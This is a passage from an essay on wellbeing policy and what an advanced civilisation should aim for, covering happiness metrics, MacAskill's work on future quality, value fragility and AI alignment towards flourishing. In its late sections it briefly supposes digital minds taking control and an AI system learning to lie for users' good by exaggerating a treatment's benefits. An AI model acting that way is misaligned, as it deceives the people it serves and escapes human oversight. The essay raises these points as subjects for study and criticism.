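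Bhutan's aim has not stopped people from leaving either. Tens of thousands have left in recent years, many of them young and educated, and often for Australia. Some may have thought they would be happier abroad, and others may have wanted higher incomes for their families. In 2022 the government abolished its Gross National Happiness Commission in a civil service reform and gave the commission's planning work to other offices. Bhutan is not among the 147 countries ranked in the 2026 *World Happiness Report*, so recent ladder scores cannot help settle how well its people are doing.

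New Zealand made a more limited attempt in 2019, when Jacinda Ardern's government presented a "wellbeing budget". Its priorities included child poverty, the prospects of Māori and Pacific people, and mental health, for which it set aside NZ$1.9 billion. A 2020 law required governments to set out wellbeing objectives with their budgets and the Treasury to report regularly on wellbeing. After the 2023 election, a new coalition returned to more conventional economic priorities and moved to repeal these requirements.

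New Zealand ranks 11th in the latest *World Happiness Report*, but its under-25s have had one of the larger falls in happiness since 2006–2010. This does not show that the 2019 budget failed, because the period began long before it and included a pandemic, and nobody knows how young people would have fared under an ordinary budget. The clearer lesson is that one government's statement of aims did not bind the next.

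Britain's statistics office has asked people about their life satisfaction since 2011. In 2021 the Treasury told officials that they could value one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000, and adjust the figure for later years. The lower value came from what the government already paid for a year of healthy life, and the higher one from research on how income affects life satisfaction. At the central value, the 2,000 WELLBYs from the bus service would be worth £26 million. If the service cost £22 million, its benefits would exceed its cost at £13,000 per WELLBY but not at £10,000, when they would be worth only £20 million.

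That range probably understates the uncertainty, because the higher value depends on how much income matters compared with other things, which is the kind of estimate Kaiser and Lepinteur found least reliable. Even so, leaving loneliness out of the calculation would in practice value it at zero, which is surely a worse estimate than £10,000 or £16,000.

Frijters and colleagues argue that such measures would change what governments spend money on. Their model explained 19% of the differences in adult life satisfaction in a large British survey. Household income accounted for about 10% of that explained share, or about 2% of all the differences, which was less than mental health, physical health, or having a partner and a job. They therefore recommend more spending on mental health and on teaching emotional skills. But some factors that explain many of the differences, such as having a partner,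 are hard for a government to change, so officials also need trials that show what each programme achieves for its cost.

In 2019 they hoped that Britain's What Works Centre for Wellbeing would collect such evidence, but the centre closed in 2024. None of the three governments made average happiness its single aim, so their experience does not show what would happen if a state applied Bentham's principle literally. It does show that officials can add wellbeing to ordinary policy-making and that their successors can remove it.

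### Gaming the measure

A state that took Bentham literally would give officials a strong reason to raise its happiness score without improving anyone's life. The Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer warned that once average happiness becomes an official target, governments will manipulate it and citizens will answer surveys strategically. A government could leave prisoners and homeless people out of the sample, move the survey to the summer, or change the order of the questions. Angus Deaton found that Americans rated their lives markedly lower when interviewers had just asked them about politics. Citizens might report misery to attract public money to their town.

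Frijters and colleagues admit that people can lie about their satisfaction and that whoever designs the questionnaire can easily manipulate the results. They argue that a measure can be useful without being perfect. British health officials have long compared treatments by the years of healthy life they add. That measure had obvious faults at first, which researchers gradually reduced, and it made spending on new medicines more rational. Governments have also manipulated figures for unemployment and public debt, and the usual remedy has been to keep collecting them through an independent statistics office.

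This remedy works better for a country than for a school. A person answering an anonymous national survey of thousands has little reason to lie, since her answer will barely affect the average. But if a head teacher's pay depends on how happy 200 pupils say they are, she can tell them that low scores will embarrass the school. Governments would be wiser to use happiness surveys to compare programmes in trials run by researchers who gain nothing from a good result than to use them to reward or punish individual managers.

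Frey and Stutzer went further and argued that governments should not try to maximise happiness at all, but should improve the institutions within which people pursue it. Their research had found that people were more satisfied in Swiss cantons with stronger rights to vote directly on laws. Utilitarians can accept much of this advice, because if better institutions make people happier, a government that aims at happiness has a reason to provide them. The evidence for the advice also came from happiness surveys, so Frey and Stutzer's approach still requires surveys that people answer honestly.

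### When aiming at happiness defeats itself

Sidgwick observed that people who want pleasure too much tend to get less of it, which he called the fundamental paradox of hedonism. Someone who keeps checking whether she is enjoying a concert stops listening to the music. Experiments give this some support. In 2011 Iris Mauss and colleagues had women read an article praising the benefits of happiness and then watch a cheerful film. These women enjoyed the film less than women who had read a different article, partly because they were disappointed by their own feelings.

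The paradox applies less directly to states. A person who monitors her own mood interferes with the experience she is trying to have, but a ministry can study the effects of aircraft noise without making anyone think about happiness. A ban on night flights will help people near the airport sleep better, whether the ministry introduced it to improve their happiness or their health.

The same difficulty arises when a government promises to make people happy, because citizens may begin to compare their lives with the promise. Grant Duncan, a New Zealand political scientist, argued in 2010 that people's expectations of governments and their level of trust in them are obstacles to making happiness a direct objective. A voter who distrusts the government may well resent its interest in her feelings. Sidgwick advised individuals to pursue other things for their own sake. A state could adapt this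 advice by telling its citizens about cleaner air, quieter streets and shorter waiting lists, and leaving the satisfaction scores to its analysts.

But a democratic government should not hide the aim it uses to set its budget. If it closes a library because analysts estimate that a clinic would produce more WELLBYs, the people who used the library are entitled to know the reason and to dispute it. The government can publish these calculations without making happiness a slogan.

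### Experts and voters

Publishing the calculations only partly answers the worry that experts will take over decisions that belong to voters. Annie Austin argued in 2016 that the dominance of happiness in wellbeing policy had pushed aside other ideas of a good life, and that the capability approach leaves more room for public debate. Ian Bache and colleagues, also in 2016, called wellbeing a "wicked problem", meaning one where people disagree about the nature of the problem as well as the solution, a disagreement that better data cannot remove.

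Frijters and colleagues reply that life satisfaction is the more democratic measure. They argue that it respects people as political agents because each person judges her own life by her own standards. Helliwell and colleagues make a similar point against indices, which depend on researchers' opinions about what to include. A single question does leave more to the respondent than Bhutan's 33 indicators do, since a monk and a banker can both answer 8 for different reasons.

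Yet judging one's own life is different from deciding what the state should do. A woman may rate her life at 8 and still think the government should spend more on refugees, even if that lowered her own rating slightly. The survey records her satisfaction but not her opinion about justice, whereas an election lets her express both. Frijters and colleagues note that in the choices Benjamin and colleagues studied, a model using only people's expected happiness explained 38% of the variation, and adding eleven other aspects of life raised that only to 41%. But most of those choices were about people's own lives, such as which job to take, so they do not show how much citizens would give up for other people's rights.

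Experts already have great influence over policies that rely on national income, and few voters know how statisticians calculate it. Replacing income with happiness would not create that problem, and it might make some of the experts' assumptions easier to understand. But it could make the problem worse if ministers treated the happiness total as decisive. If a parliament learned that closing village schools would raise average satisfaction by 0.02 points, it could still vote to keep them open because the villagers had a fair claim to a school nearby or because its members doubted the estimate.

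## What an advanced civilisation should aim for

A civilisation that could design new kinds of minds or settle other star systems would face some decisions that are very hard to reverse. The things people value, such as happiness and flourishing, might also no longer occur together, so it might have to choose between them. By contrast, a parliament that closes its village schools by mistake can reopen them, and it seldom has to choose between happiness and flourishing because a good school usually serves both.

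In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) explains why aiming for happiness and aiming for flourishing might lead to different futures. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists give similar practical advice today because money, health and education help people on all three theories. Their advice diverges once everyone has plenty of these. A hedonist who could design minds might fill the world with beings in constant bliss who know nothing and love nobody. An objective list theorist would think this future lacked almost everything worth having. If she filled the world with scholars and friends instead, the hedonist would think she had wasted resources that could have supported far more pleasure.

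In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people with different values to walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions. Two walkers whose directions differ by ten degrees will be less than two metres apart after ten metres, but about 17 miles apart after a hundred miles. Similarly, powerful technology lets people pursue their values much further, so small differences in values can lead them towards very different futures.

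### Engineered happiness

In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the British philosopher David Pearce argued that people should use genetic engineering and other technology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, including wild animals. People would still move between degrees of bliss, because if they felt no difference between success and failure, they would have little reason to act. A man whose mood now ranges from −5 to 5 might range from 5 to 15, so a mistake would still feel worse than a success. This answers the objection that people need pain in order to learn, but not the objection that some events call for grief. If the man's daughter died, he would still feel as good as he now does on the best day of his life.

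Pearce's future still contains recognisable people. A hedonist who wants the greatest possible total of pleasure has less reason to keep them, because a human body uses most of its energy on things that produce little pleasure. Philosophers call the alternative "hedonium", matter arranged to produce the most pleasure for the resources it uses. Hedonium would not need the illusions of making friends or writing novels that Nozick's experience machine provides.

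The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects such futures because he values more than happiness. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), he recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real research could not match it. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible, but said he would make sure never to take them. Sidgwick's man who prefers a painful truth would also have refused them. Yudkowsky's more original claim concerns what happens when a very powerful civilisation, or a machine acting for it, pursues most of what people value but leaves something out.

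*Complexity of value*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, states that no short list of simple rules captures what people care about. It adds that losing even a small part of what they care about could lead to a future most people would find unacceptable, just as dialling nine out of ten digits correctly does not reach someone 90% similar to your friend. For example, a civilisation that kept every human value except novelty might replay one ideal experience for ever. Yudkowsky put the point more strongly in *Value is Fragile* (2009), writing that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth".

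The comparison with a telephone number works for some values and not for others. A universe without consciousness would contain nobody to enjoy anything, so losing consciousness would spoil the rest. But a world with love, knowledge and freedom would still have value without music, though less than it would with music. Yudkowsky himself suggests something milder in *In Praise of Boredom*, where he picks out sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. He adds that humans might want to befriend aliens who had evolved just these qualities, even though such aliens would lack a great many human values.

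A hedonist can also ask what is wrong with replaying the best experience, if nobody in it is ever bored. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill tries to answer by comparing two worlds of the same size. In Variety, everyone leads a different and excellent life. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but shows that most theories of population ethics imply the opposite:

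1. Start with Variety and raise everyone's wellbeing to that of the best-off person, while keeping their lives different. Nobody loses and most people gain, so by the stronger Pareto principle this new world is better than Variety.
2. The new world and Homogeneity have the same number of people at the same level of wellbeing. If only the levels matter, and not who has them or what their lives contain, the two worlds are equally good.
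3. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

MacAskill gives up the assumption in the second step. He proposes that each further experience of a similar kind adds less value than the one before, and that the total for that kind never passes a ceiling. Suppose *n* copies of an experience are worth *n*/(*n* + 1). A thousand copies of one experience would then be worth almost 1, while a thousand completely different experiences, at 1/2 each, would be worth 500.

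MacAskill argues that a person who could live for an enormous time would choose many kinds of wonderful experience over endless repetition of the best one, even if repetition never bored her. Most people probably would, but she would live through the whole series, whereas nobody lives through all the lives in Homogeneity. His proposal also has trouble with suffering. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* points out that if the badness of suffering has a ceiling too, a billion tortured lives could count for as much as a trillion. Without a ceiling, tiny chances of immense suffering would dominate every decision. MacAskill accepts that his view's implications for very bad worlds are hard to accept.

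### When nothing needs doing

Future people might be varied and happy but still have nothing important to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where he supposes that everything has gone well. He had earlier warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that advanced AI might destroy humanity. According to The Independent, he thinks people will at some point have to deliberate about where they want to steer the world, if they get the chance.

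If machines did all the paid work, people could still cook, keep fit, study and bring up children, much as some retired people do now. Bostrom thinks technology could also remove the reasons for many of these activities, because they are partly means to something else. A woman who runs to stay healthy would not need to run if a drug gave her the same heart and lungs, or to take Italian lessons if a device could put the language into her brain overnight. A father might suspect that a robot would look after his children better than he does.

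Bostrom argues that much of value would survive. Pleasure and the experience of beauty or understanding do not require a task. People could do things for their own sake, or set themselves artificial goals, as a golfer does when he uses a club instead of dropping the ball into the hole by hand. Some purposes would also remain because only a particular person can fulfil them. A machine could give a better wedding speech, but the bride may want her sister to give it.

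People still play chess decades after computers began beating the best players, which suggests that an activity can stay interesting when machines do it better. Games are a weaker substitute for work that other people need. A nurse who has spent her life relieving pain might find golf a poor replacement, but it would be perverse to keep patients ill so she could keep treating them. A society could reasonably see the disappearance of such purposes as a real loss and still choose to abolish disease.

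### Surviving and flourishing

Bostrom's readers may think that any future without disease or drudgery would be close enough to ideal, and that the main task is to live to see it. MacAskill disagrees. He treats the value of the future as the product of two numbers, the chance that humanity survives this century and the quality of the future if it does. "Survival" here excludes permanent loss of control, for example to AI, as well as extinction. Quality is a percentage of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. He illustrates the sum with figures of 80% and 10%, which are close to his own views:

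| | Chance of survival | Quality if humanity survives | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Survival becomes certain | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Quality becomes the best feasible | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |

Suppose civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, would reach 10% of the best feasible quality. Making survival certain would add 0.02 to the expected value of the future, while reaching the best feasible quality would add 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising quality from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat to survival. If the chance of survival were 95% and the quality 5%, reaching the best feasible quality would add 361 times as much as making survival certain.

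The result depends on how MacAskill and Moorhouse define 10%. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, and place other futures between them by comparing gambles. A future is worth 10% if it is as good as a lottery with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. So anyone who rates a peaceful, prosperous future at 10% must think that an 11% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than that future. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that it could be wrong to take such a gamble with other people's lives even if its prospects were better.

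Many people will find it hard to believe that a good future could be worth so little. Someone who thinks humanity would probably reach 90% of the best feasible quality should reverse MacAskill's priorities and put survival first. With an 80% chance of survival, the future's expected value is 0.72. Certain survival would add 0.18, and perfect quality only 0.08. The priorities change again for someone who expects more misery than happiness. If the quality is −0.1, certain survival would lower the expected value from −0.08 to −0.10.

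### Why the target may be narrow

MacAskill and Moorhouse defend the low figure by arguing that even a world most people would find wonderful could fall far short of the best. In the world they describe, a hundred billion people live on Earth or elsewhere, all of them very happy and free to live as they like. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little.

An advanced civilisation might have far too few people, if larger populations are better. Its citizens might own digital minds that enjoy their work but have no say in their own lives. Giving those minds the vote might also be unsafe, because they could soon outnumber humans and take control, which would be a disaster if something distinctively human matters. The first people to reach other star systems might claim them permanently. Societies have often made similar mistakes. Many slave-owning societies saw little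 wrong with slavery, and today people keep tens of billions of animals in miserable conditions.

The essay illustrates the danger with a simple model in which the value of a future is the product of several factors. If a society scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors, its average score is 0.78, but the product is only about 0.02 because of the one low score. With five factors, each equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected value is (½)⁵, or about 0.03.

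This result depends mostly on multiplying the scores. Averaging them would give the first society a value of 0.78. Multiplication suits consciousness, as Yudkowsky's argument did, but it suits beauty or variety less well. MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare a society with one serious flaw to a person whose life goes very well except that she has chronic pain. They suggest that her wellbeing might be closer to an ordinary person's than to that of the luckiest people alive. That is plausible, but it means the pain makes her life much worse without making it almost worthless.

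The model also assumes that the scores are independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably get other things right too. Suppose there are only two issues, and a society has an even chance of scoring 0 or 1 on each. The expected product is 0.25 if the scores are independent and 0.5 if they always match. The model therefore shows how a good future could miss most of its potential, but it gives little reason to choose 10% over 40%.

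### Convergence and trade

People may well hit a narrow target if they aim for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim to build them. People in the future might likewise work out what is best and then do it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would. Much of today's agreement concerns things such as health and wealth, which are useful for almost any goal. Past moral progress also depended a lot on victims of injustice campaigning against it. But chickens cannot campaign, and engineers could design digital servants that never want to. People might become more generous once they had everything they wanted for themselves, but billionaires show little sign of this. They give away around $50 billion a year, while the roughly $16 trillion they own would yield about $800 billion a year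 at a 5% return.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument is a dilemma. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learned them would not want to act on them. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to reach the same conclusions, however long they reflect. A critic might answer that humans are alike enough to agree with one another, even if aliens would not agree with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the agreement would have to be extremely precise. Even two convinced hedonists would need to agree on which experiences are best and which kind of brain produces them most efficiently. This reply is strong if, as they think, few kinds of future would be nearly as good as the best, but weaker if many would.

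They place more hope in trade, which would let a minority with the right values achieve a great deal. If most people want a happy human society and a few want the greatest possible total wellbeing, the majority could have the whole Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and each side would get almost everything it wanted. A hedonist and someone who prizes wisdom might also agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. Trade works less well when two groups each want every galaxy for incompatible purposes.

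It also lets people blackmail each other. A man who cares nothing for animals could threaten to torment millions of them unless someone who does care gives him what he wants. If people carried out even a few such threats, the suffering could cancel out much of the good. And if a handful of people controlled everything, the bargaining might not include anyone who holds the best values.

MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. These arguments raised his estimate to nearly 10%, which he revised to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. An estimate that can change this much is a summary of his judgement rather than a measurement.

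### Whether anyone can steer that far

Even a correct estimate would show only how much there is to gain, and MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is how hard that gain would be to achieve. On his figures, one percentage point of quality is worth eight times as much as one percentage point of survival. But suppose a billion pounds could raise either the chance of survival from 80% to 81% or the quality of the future from 10% to 10.1%. The first would add 0.001 to the future's expected value and the second 0.0008, so the money should go towards survival. He therefore claims only that the two causes are of roughly similar priority.

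Improving the far future also requires effects that last. New Zealand's wellbeing law barely outlived the government that passed it, and nobody knows how to influence people thousands of years from now. MacAskill thinks AI may soon allow some group to set the course of civilisation more firmly than any government has. If he is right, people alive now may have unusual influence, but using it to make good values permanent would also prevent later generations from correcting any mistakes in those values.

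His proposals are mostly meant to avoid this. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends preventing anyone from using AI to establish an autocracy, putting off decisions about who owns space, making new global institutions explicitly temporary, and slowing the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems would rapidly improve AI. Each leaves more choices for later. They are easier to defend than steering towards one particular future, though it is unclear who would carry them out or whether they would work.

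### Survival, knowledge and growth

Others would give survival clear priority. Bostrom proposed in 2002, as a rule of thumb, that people should maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome, one in which no catastrophe wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord argued that humanity should make itself safe from such catastrophes before deciding what else to do. People who disagree about nearly everything else can usually support this aim, including those who simply do not want themselves and their families to die.

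However, survival is a means rather than a final aim, since few people would want humanity to last a million years in misery. MacAskill adds that a world which only just escapes destruction is more likely than others to be badly run, which makes its survival less valuable than it first appears. But this difference hardly matters to the people alive at the time, who would be saved either way.

The physicist David Deutsch puts the growth of knowledge at the centre. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that all evils come from a lack of knowledge, and that people can solve any problem whose solution the laws of physics allow. On his view, no society can reach a final perfect state, because every solution raises new problems, and a society must above all protect its ability to find and correct mistakes. This explains well why a civilisation should keep free speech and science whatever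 else it wants. It is less helpful about mistakes that leave nobody to correct them. Deutsch would answer that caution is also risky, because a society that slows down meets unexpected dangers with less knowledge.

Effective accelerationists, members of a movement that began online in 2022, want technology to advance as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, one of its founders, hopes that civilisation will capture and use ever more energy, and claims that physics favours this growth. The movement's early statements express no special loyalty to biological humans. But even if matter does tend to organise itself this way, it doesn't follow that people should help. A tumour also grows by taking in more energy. By Verdon's standard, a universe full of powerful machines that felt nothing would be a success, though most people who care about anybody's wellbeing would call it a failure.

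In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argued that everything good depends on growth. On this view, growth is a means to other things, such as longer lives and more freedom to choose how to live. A hedonist or a follower of Nussbaum could agree with much of this, but would want to know which kinds of growth deliver these things, since Easterlin's evidence suggests that higher incomes may not keep making rich countries happier.

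### Keeping options open

A civilisation unsure which of these aims is right could postpone the choice. MacAskill and Ord have promoted a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, would take its time to work out what kind of society is best. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes the broader idea of a "viatopia", a state of society from which people are likely to reach an excellent future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares a society aiming for viatopia to a teenager who does not know what she wants to do but knows that a good education will keep her options open.

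MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and try to build it, but many past utopias look appalling to later readers. Popper preferred "piecemeal engineering", in which governments solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks piecemeal engineering gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, such as when a society must decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to make it safer.

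He suggests that a viatopia would need things that are useful whatever people eventually choose, an idea he takes from Rawls's primary goods. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. Nagel's objection to Rawls applies here too, because wealth and technology suit some ways of life better than others. Abundance might draw children away from a community that wants to live simply. Keeping every option open is also not neutral towards people who, like Leo XIV, think some kinds of human enhancement should not be options.

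Waiting also has drawbacks. If a century of reflection delayed a cure for ageing, billions of people would die in the meantime, and somebody would have to hold power while the discussion went on. These drawbacks count against a long reflection that suspended all major change, but they do not rule out the proposal, since a civilisation could cure diseases while putting off decisions it could never undo, such as dividing up the galaxy.

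Cosmos Institute makes a different objection to theories that rank possible futures. It draws on Mill's argument that people discover which lives are good by trying them, and on Popper's point that nobody can know today what people will learn tomorrow. On this view, variety matters mainly because people learn from it what is worth wanting. This is a reasonable criticism of any attempt to calculate the best future from a map of all possible experiences. It is a weak objection to viatopia, which leaves room for people to try different lives. It also does not show that ranking futures is pointless, since Cosmos Institute accepts that some are much better than others.

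People's experiments may change their values as well as their ways of life. In *Axiological Futurism*, John Danaher complains that writers about the future often imagine enormous changes in technology but hardly any in values. For much of history, most societies treated women and slaves as morally inferior, and Buddhist communities today tend to value righteous anger and the individual self much less than Western liberals do. Danaher proposes a systematic study of how values could change, to map the possibilities rather than predict which will come true. He argues that even someone certain that today's values are correct has a reason to join in, because she will want to protect them.

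It is hard to say whose standards people should use to judge such changes. Many past societies would have despised the modern world for its lack of honour and martial courage, but few people now regard that as a serious criticism. A future that would shock us might therefore still be good. But if any values were acceptable as long as their holders were content, engineering a population to love its rulers would be acceptable too. Values that people reach through experience and open argument deserve more trust than values that somebody installs in them.

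In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's new institute, Stephen Cave (2026) thinks that averting disaster is not enough and that people also need visions of utopia. He argues for a pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope, with the upheavals of the twentieth century in mind. His position is closer to MacAskill's than the word "utopianism" suggests, since both want a positive goal and distrust blueprints. Cave seems right that people are unlikely to make sacrifices merely to keep their options open. A picture of a better society can motivate them, as long as they remain free to revise it.

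### Flourishing as a target for AI systems

Some researchers want to build such a goal into AI systems. Work on AI alignment, which tries to make these systems act as people intend, has concentrated on preventing harm. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose that AI should also actively support human and ecological flourishing. The group includes researchers from universities, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare their proposal to positive psychology, which arose because tests for mental illness could not show what a good life is. Similarly, a chatbot can refuse every dangerous request and still flatter its users or waste their time.

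Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that training a system towards flourishing might prevent such faults together, instead of leaving engineers to fix them one by one. Their main support for this hypothesis is an analogy with studies in which positive psychology reduced psychiatric symptoms.

They recognise that the idea could become paternalistic, because a system might contain hidden assumptions about the good life and nudge people towards a narrow set of values while presenting this as kindness. They therefore want users and communities to choose the goals, and many separate bodies, not one company or government, to oversee the systems. Suppose a student asks a chatbot to write her essay. If she had earlier asked it to make her a better writer, it could reasonably offer to help her with a draft instead. If it made the same offer because the company had decided on its own that writing would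 be good for her, the company would be treating her much as Kant's paternal ruler treats his subjects.

This distinction is sound, but it doesn't settle the hardest cases. Most people never tell a chatbot what they want from their lives, so it has to infer this. A person's goals can also conflict, as when a lonely man wants both to make friends and to talk to the chatbot all evening. And when a community chooses a system's goals, it may do so for members who disagree, including girls whose fathers think they need no schooling.

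In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) would leave less to users' and communities' preferences. They argue that people often reward agreement over accuracy, and that many values people hold make their societies worse. They want every AI system to solve the user's problem competently while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond these fixed requirements, it could adapt to different cultures and to legitimate disagreements about values.

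Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a limit because a system that optimised only for results would learn to lie for people's own good. It might exaggerate a treatment's benefits, for example, because a patient with more faith in the treatment may be more likely to keep taking it. Kazeev and Phan would forbid lying even when it helps, which makes honesty a side constraint in Nozick's sense. Any attempt to make AI promote flourishing would be safer with such a rule.

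Somebody still has to define their minimum standard. Lawfulness is a doubtful ideal where the law is unjust, and Kazeev and Phan accept that some governments require AI systems to endorse particular claims, so developers must either comply or leave the market. Users who dislike a system's values can switch to another more easily than citizens can change countries, but status quo bias may make them slow to change default settings. If so, the companies that choose the defaults will decide what flourishing means for most users.
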